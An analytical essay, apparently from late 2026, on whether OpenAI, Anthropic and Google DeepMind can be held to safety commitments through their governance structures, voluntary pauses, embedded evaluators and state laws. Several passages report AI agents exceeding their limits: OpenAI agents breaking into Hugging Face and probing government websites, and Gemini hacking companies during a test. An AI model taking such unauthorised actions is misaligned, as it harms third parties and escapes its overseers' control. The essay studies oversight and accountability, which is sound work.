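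The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them or the foundation abandons its charitable purpose. A donor usually can't, so even a funder that had given OpenAI $30 million would normally have to persuade a state to act. The states are better enforcers than most of the company's allies because they don't depend on its money. They can insist that the foundation keep its power to dismiss directors, but they would have a much harder time making the foundation use that power wisely.

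In Fortune (2026), the governance expert Fried argues that the foundation's directors are no more constrained than the directors were in 2023. He doesn't expect the current board, which Altman chose, to do anything drastic soon, but he worries about less congenial successors. His example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board fought publicly with the company's owner, Unilever. A safety-focused actor would hope for the independence that worries Fried, because a board has to be able to surprise the chief executive in order to stop him.

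### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by the time of the crisis, and in 2023 they set up a different kind of control, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust holds a special class of stock (Class T), which lets it elect a growing number of directors. The trust can now elect four of the seven directors.

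The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they thought he was about to do something reckless, they would first have to persuade or replace the four directors they elect. Those four could then outvote the other three and order him to stop, or dismiss him. The staff would then have to obey the board.

For much of 2026 the trust didn't have even this majority in practice. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but not in an ordinary vote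 on whether to train a model. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

The trust's three remaining choices were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People who have run large organisations may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, but they may also be slower to believe that a profitable model could be catastrophic.

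According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That notice would help against a hasty sale, but less against a dangerous training run inside the company.

Shareholders can also overrule the trust. Anthropic has said since 2023 that a large enough supermajority of them could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Anthropic's prospectus, filed later that month for its share listing, gave more detail. As thezvi reads it, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The employees would vote through a special class of shares, and each person's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they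 have pledged to charity.

If this reading is right, Anthropic's written rules allow something close to what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the chief executive and his staff together defeated the board that was supposed to oversee him. Anthropic's employees might side with the trust, since many of them joined because of the company's safety practices. But in a dispute they would hear from seven founders they work with every day and five trustees they may never have met.

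### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the shares closed 17% above that price on the first day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

The listing gave outside investors very little control. Before it, investors who had bought preferred shares in earlier funding rounds elected one director. The trust still elects four directors, while a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on the other three and on most other shareholder matters, so outside investors can't outvote the founders on these. According to InfoCom, the founders decide by majority how to vote this share, so Amodei can't control it alone. Anthropic warned in the filing that its decisions might conflict with "short, medium or long-term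 financial interests", as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, their special share disappears 450 days later. The trust's power to elect directors can continue after that, so thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, but probably long after the decisions that matter most.

The founders can still face commercial pressure without a shareholder vote. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. $69.8 billion of this is due within a year, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. thezvi adds that the company's plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose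 to its rivals if this fails.

Anthropic, however, had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to receive about $79 billion from the listing. Together these would cover the next year's commitments three times over, even if it earned nothing. It could therefore afford to delay a model for several months. A delay of several years would be much harder, because the commitments are so large that the company has to keep growing to meet them.

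Even the charitable giving tied to the listing depends on the share price. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) describes a plan to put 5% of the company's shares into a fund for public causes. Pledges by founders and employees would bring the total for such causes to about 20%. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees, so that 20% would be worth about $300 billion. An unselfish employee would therefore have a reason to back the founders if the trust wanted a long pause.

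The listing also gave outsiders one new power. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. If the company is unlisted, they must together own at least 2% of its shares, which for Anthropic would have been about $22 billion of stock at the offer price. If it is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, which a safety group could afford. The group would probably lose, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved. But it could bring a case, which no outside group could do at OpenAI in 2023.

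On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A listed company can be liable for misleading investors, but courts often consider assurances this general too vague to sue over. Under the promise, Anthropic also judges for itself when it is confident enough.

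### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders sought control after selling the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology. Google never published a list of members, and the board reportedly met only once. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

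Google owned DeepMind and paid for its research and computers, so it could refuse to accept a binding structure. DeepMind's leaders could have threatened to resign, but if they had left, they would have lost the computers. The best time to ask for a binding structure was before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement.

### How safety-focused people changed their minds

Many safety-focused people trusted OpenAI less after 2023. Jan Leike, who had led its team working on how to control superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached very powerful AI. In June he and other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right that employees could use without a board seat,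 to warn the public about risks without fear of retaliation.

The change also affected recruitment. In 2024 some people urged 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser popular among effective altruists, to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. It kept listing some roles focused on safety or security, but not the company's other jobs. This partly withdrew the talent that safety-focused people had been supplying.

Others lost faith in OpenAI but still thought it worthwhile to work with AI companies. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. They could reasonably answer Toner and McCauley that OpenAI's staff sided with Altman because too few of them shared the board's concerns, and that the same dispute might end differently at a company with different staff. Nobody has tested this at Anthropic, where there is no publicly known case of the trust overruling the founders on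 anything important.

Like Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI in 2017 while advising Open Philanthropy. He was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and he also attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote, according to Stokel-Walker. He therefore has a better chance than most outsiders of learning about a dangerous model in time, but to stop it he would need to persuade his colleagues, most of whom sit on both boards.

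## Whether AI companies slow down when slowing is costly

If a company stops voluntarily, nobody has to overrule it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to hold back in certain circumstances, and both held back in 2026, though mostly for reasons that had little to do with those promises.

### Three promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival got close to artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would help that rival instead of competing with it. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI has not announced that any rival qualifies.

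The clause suits a situation in which one project is years ahead. Suppose a rival leads OpenAI by three months and has a 55% chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI would then have nearly the same chance, and could honestly say that it didn't know who would succeed first. OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its directors reportedly asked Dario Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, but they were looking for a new chief executive at the time. In September 2026 Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that AI companies should slow down, and OpenAI went on competing with Anthropic. None of this clearly breaks the promise, and it is hard to see what would.

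OpenAI's second promise was easier to check. In July 2023 it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control superintelligence, and said it would dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. This promise did not depend on a future event, because the team was supposed to get computing power from the start. But OpenAI itself tracked how much the team received, and it did not publish the figures.

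Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The wording left OpenAI a good deal of room. If a company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, 20% of that is 20 units, or 5 a year for four years. If its total then doubled every year, it would have 800 units by July 2026, and the promised 5 would be about 0.6% of them. So the promise, read narrowly, would soon have required only a small share of OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI still seems not to have kept it. Allies can learn much more about how a company would act in a crisis from its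 breaking an easy promise in normal times than from its keeping one.

Anthropic made the third promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it didn't yet have the safeguards their level required. Anthropic tested the models itself. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

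The policy faced a small test in February 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which follows a Bloomberg report, says Amodei called the delay painful. He kept a promise against the company's immediate interest, but the delay lasted only a few days.

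In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing. Anthropic argued that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish reports on the risks of its models, which may help outside evaluators and legislators hold every company to a standard.

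Critics answer that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and that the new exception covers the cases where its allies most needed the promise. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a slowdown that would apply only if every rival slowed down too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would do little good. But it benefited from the promise for more than two years while recruiting people who cared about safety, and it withdrew the promise before anyone could show that a pause was due. It did so openly, which at least gave its allies a chance to reconsider, whereas OpenAI's researchers had to ask for their computing power to find out whether they would get it.

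### OpenAI's pauses after the break-in

On 18 August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused one part of its training, the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also broken into or probed government websites in the United States and Australia. On 25 September it stopped training its most capable models, and three days later it announced it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns.

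These pauses were responses to incidents, and even a company acting only in its own interest might have made them. An agent that may attack other people's computers is of little use to business customers and creates legal risk for OpenAI. California's attorney general, who sued in November, counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that was behaving well but that assessments suggested was dangerous.

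*The New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI's executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model tests to keep releases on schedule. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises that report alongside the pauses. If the report is accurate, OpenAI gave warnings from its staff less weight before the incidents than afterwards, whereas an ally would want a company to listen when the warnings are first raised.

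But a company can respond to an incident by doing much less than OpenAI did. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI stopped training and gave up a release, which was a sacrifice even if it had good commercial reasons.

### The promise to let evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Most of his plan depended on other companies or governments. The part Anthropic could do alone was to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and he immediately committed Anthropic to that.

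Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that he didn't think OpenAI had to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no such commitment. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown. The case may well fail, but it gives some basis to the fear that competition law might discourage a joint pause.

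Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an odd choice because the consulting firm already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and Anthropic would pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

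The second choice was much better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work with employee-like access. The six researchers have laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic has also given up the right to block METR's reports. It can still remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator with this much access, and evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish.

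METR had been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and published a report on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Investors may have liked the finding, though it alarmed people who fear self-improving AI, so publishing it then may have been less brave than it looks.

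OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, but it gave no starting date. OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

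Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who had worked on safety. He called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

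Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI picked credible partners for useful work but did not do what Altman promised. Goodfire's findings, for example, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its job looks like contract work. OpenAI linked the programme to the accord it signed at the White House on 29 September, which asks only for independent assessment, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's version falls short of full employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has secrets to protect.

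By December 2026, Anthropic had largely kept the pledge, at least with METR, while OpenAI had kept a weaker version of it. The pledge was easy to keep, because letting in six outsiders risks leaks and embarrassment but hardly delays a model. OpenAI can't blame its rivals for falling short, since its closest rival had already gone further.

### What Anthropic's delay cost

Neither company stopped releasing models after Amodei's essay, and customers would have noticed no slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and new versions of its two most capable models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. These releases don't contradict the essay, which called for slower progress rather than a halt, and Anthropic had presumably trained Opus 5.5 before the essay came out.

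Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote on 30 November that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security and alignment by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei also puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

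If "a few months" means three, a lead lasts 13 weeks. The most that each delay could have cost, as a share of such a lead, is then:

| Delay | Length | Largest share of a 13-week lead | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Under 1 week | 8% | Its own policy |
| OpenAI's first training pause, 2026 | 2 weeks | 15% | An incident |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in capabilities research | 2 weeks per model | 15% | Precaution |
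| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | 46% | Precaution |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos, 2026 | About 4 months | All of it | Precaution |

Anthropic's delays reduce its lead by less than their full length. It held Mythos back from February to June because it considered the model too dangerous for the public, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. So even by his account, the four-month wait reduced the lead by less than four months. He also acknowledges in a note that smaller research projects are continuing during the pretraining delay and will make up for part of it. If they make up for a third, Anthropic loses four weeks, or 31% of the lead.

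The company's lead over OpenAI may hardly have changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had also lost about this much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If both companies lose a month, neither falls behind the other, though Google could gain on both.

The delay probably won't cost Anthropic much money either, because it can keep selling its existing models. Its third-quarter revenue was just under $70 billion at an annual rate. If the new model would raise that by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, or 2% of what the company raised from its listing. Investors did not seem worried. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though some of the buying was unrelated to the announcement because a large index provider was adding the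 company to its indexes that day.

The delay is a weaker signal that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety because Anthropic also had a selfish reason to protect its model weights. Suppose a thief could wipe out a nine-month lead over Chinese companies, and Anthropic values a week of lead over any rival equally. Losing four weeks would then be worth it if the delay made theft 10 percentage points less likely. That is a large reduction, but Anthropic says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, so self-interest could explain much of the delay.

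The staff changes are better evidence. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic could have used these people to stay ahead. The move would also be hard to fake, because the staff know what they work on. Some of them work on security, which a selfish company would also want, but such a company would have less reason to put so many people on alignment.

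Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* also reports that Anthropic postponed the full internal use of one advanced model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Postponing internal use could be the costliest of these measures because it directly slows research, but that depends on how long the postponement lasted.

One commenter asked whether the delay might be a normal gap between training runs, which Anthropic would have spent refining its latest models anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because nobody had published the original November date. But Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches is very sceptical about the company's motives but believes Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries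 legal risk.

The two-week wait is even harder to check. It covers only research meant to make future models more capable, and exempts work on alignment, safety and security. Anthropic decides how to classify each project, and one that makes a model follow instructions better could count as either. The company hasn't said that anyone outside it will review the records. METR's team could be well placed to do so.

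### Whether the companies wanted public favour

The September statements came seven weeks before the American midterm elections, at a time when both companies were expected to go public. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The AP report, carried by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), also quotes Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team. She said that talk of existential risk was again taking priority over present dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

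Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed to its training pause, and a spokesperson said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

The companies also had a political reason to speak up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. A company that expects a strict law might sensibly propose a milder one.

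David Sacks, a former Trump official, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or using fear to get rules that suited it. In September 2026 he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was another attempt at regulatory capture, or an "election-season psyop". By that test, the companies did better than he expected. OpenAI stopped training 13 days later and Anthropic delayed its next model, though no law required either to do so. But Sacks set no minimum, so he could still say that six weeks was too little.

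Tech Trenches supports the charge with a calendar on which each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 falls close to a product launch or a financing event. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because such events were frequent. In the 80 days from Amodei's first essay to his second, Anthropic launched models twice, published its prospectus and listed its shares. Of those days, 69 (86%) were within 11 days of at least one of these events, so a warning on a randomly chosen date would probably have looked suspicious too.

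If Anthropic mainly wanted to impress voters and new shareholders, it also made poor use of the pretraining delay. Before the election, it mentioned the delay only as a business risk in a long prospectus, and Amodei didn't write about it until 30 November, after both the election and the share sale. Securities rules could also explain his silence, since they discourage companies from promoting themselves just before a listing. Altman's decision is harder to fit to the theory. On the day of the first essay, he ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

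The people involved may believe what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their fears. The commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere, but thought their concern made it look acceptable for everyone else to build AI too. Sincerity and advantage mostly went together at Anthropic from 2023 to 2026, when its reputation for caution attracted both researchers and customers.

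An ally should therefore care less about the motive than about what happens when caution stops being popular or useful. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected Amodei not to fake a pause unless superintelligence was only a few months away, because doing so earlier would lose trust for little gain. The same reasoning leads companies to keep promises in ordinary years and break them when the stakes jump. An ally should next watch whether Anthropic starts training in January. Anthropic hasn't published the standard its security and alignment have to meet, so if it does start, outsiders won't know whether it met the standard or lowered it.

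## Whether AI companies support binding safety laws

A company that delays its own model can resume training whenever it likes, but it can't repeal a law on its own. A law also binds its competitors, so the company can't argue that they would race ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for regulation in general terms. An ally can learn more from their positions on particular bills, especially positions they took while legislators were still deciding.

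### The California bill that failed

In 2024 Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, proposed SB 1047. The bill would have required anyone who spent more than $100 million training a model to adopt a safety plan. The plan would have had to include enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model wouldn't cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or over $500 million of damage. The state could have sued a developer over an inadequate plan before any harm occurred. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes amendments that added outside audits from 2028 and a board to oversee a new agency, the Frontier Model Division.

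On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some. It wanted companies to decide what their safety plans contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a company had no plan, didn't follow its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Anthropic also wanted to drop the new agency and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident. In return, a company whose poor plan had contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it, even if a terrorist had misused the model.

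Anthropic had a reasonable argument for relying on liability instead of safety practices set by law. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to one product had already exposed many ambiguities, so officials with no experience of building AI models could easily have written bad practices into law. But liability deters a company least when the damage would exceed what the company is worth.

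Wiener accepted many of the changes and said he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). The new version dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this" and did not ask Newsom to sign.

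The other large companies gave Wiener less support. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty, while Google and Meta sent him letters of concern, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto. But Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, said California should probably pass the bill.

Both chambers passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. Stronger support from Anthropic might not have prevented the veto, because members of Newsom's own party also opposed the bill. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still found "substantial problems" in the amended text, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* reports that eight Democratic members of Congress asked for a veto. Still, like a funder who pays in advance, Wiener made the mistake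 of weakening his bill before Anthropic had committed to support it, and Anthropic responded with a list of pros and cons.

### The laws that passed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less of developers. The bill requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report serious incidents and to protect whistleblowers. An earlier version also required outside audits from 2030, but in late August 2025 a committee removed that requirement and raised the threshold for coverage from $100 million to $500 million, as the blogger nomadsvagabonds describes in *The Safe Harbor Trap*.

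Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, after those cuts but days before the legislature's final vote, so its support could still have helped. Newsom signed the bill that month. The law resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal, including the 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, but it leaves out shared liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic called "the core of the proposal" at the time.

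OpenAI's position on SB 53 is less clear. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom about state AI rules without naming the bill. His main request, quoted by PYMNTS, was that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such a federal agreement, so under his proposal California could have imposed few separate requirements on it. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

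A year later Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*, says OpenAI opposed the law. Lehane's August 2025 letter asked for a way around state rules rather than the bill's defeat, but people trying to pass SB 53 at the time would not have seen that as support.

On 22 August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training and testing and by adding stricter cybersecurity rules. These changes would have restricted OpenAI at the stage where it had just failed. The legislature had nine days left in its session to act on the request.

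In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried publicly that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, although Anthropic took no official position. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the amended version.

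Illinois's SB 315 went further in 2026 by adding the independent audits that California had dropped. In an essay that June, Amodei said Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois approach, which pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. But that spring OpenAI had also backed another Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* quotes its spokesperson praising that bill for reducing serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

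In July, Lehane (2026) praised the three state laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as the beginning of a national standard. He also warned states against "policy creep" and against technical reviews that federal experts could do better. Eight weeks later, OpenAI endorsed two more California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Both bills concern assessors' qualifications more than what a developer must do when an assessor finds something alarming.

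Both California bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September 2026, and Newsom signed them the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI also endorsed two other California bills that day, on chatbots for children and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. It said it had reconsidered some of the four bills because AI capabilities had recently jumped. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had earlier lobbied against some of them.

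The companies' support therefore tended to come after legislators had weakened a bill or finished voting on it. The companies may have acted in good faith, since a narrower bill may be a better one, and Anthropic said in advance what it would accept. But an ally who hopes for help with a strict law has little evidence that either company would provide it, because neither clearly backed the strictest version of SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act while it was still before the legislature.

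### Political donations

Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that owns part of OpenAI, and its two founders gave $50 million in total. *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the fund opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races.

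Hashim and Irwin report that by mid-October 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million to oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores wrote the RAISE Act and sponsored it in the New York Assembly. Money from OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against him, although OpenAI now lists the act among the laws it has supported.

OpenAI answered that the Brockmans had given the money in a personal capacity. Brockman had written in 2025 that supporting AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks, while funding a group that opposes candidates who support regulation.

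Even a legally personal gift can show what a company's president wants. OpenAI is also less clearly separate from the fund than its answer suggests, because Hashim and Irwin say that Lehane helped found the fund. Lehane later wrote OpenAI's call for mandatory safety rules.

The Brockmans reportedly withdrew a further $25 million after the backlash among OpenAI's staff, but Leading the Future kept the first $25 million. The withdrawal is better evidence of the staff's influence than of a change in Brockman's views.

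Anthropic gave $20 million to the rival group Public First Action on 12 February 2026. The company complained that "vast resources" were flowing to opponents of AI safety efforts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026). By October, Anthropic had given at least $40 million. Public First Action opposes federal preemption of state AI laws and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties.

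Anthropic gave this money as a company, so it can't disown the gift later. But at its third-quarter rate, it took in $40 million about every five hours, so the donation cost it too little to be a strong signal of commitment. The money could still matter a great deal in politics, since it is more than Leading the Future had spent in total by mid-October.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of Congress

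In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the testing methods, danger thresholds and assessors that the rules would depend on. If Congress had enacted the blueprint in that form, it could have overridden state laws before anyone had worked out how to test a model.

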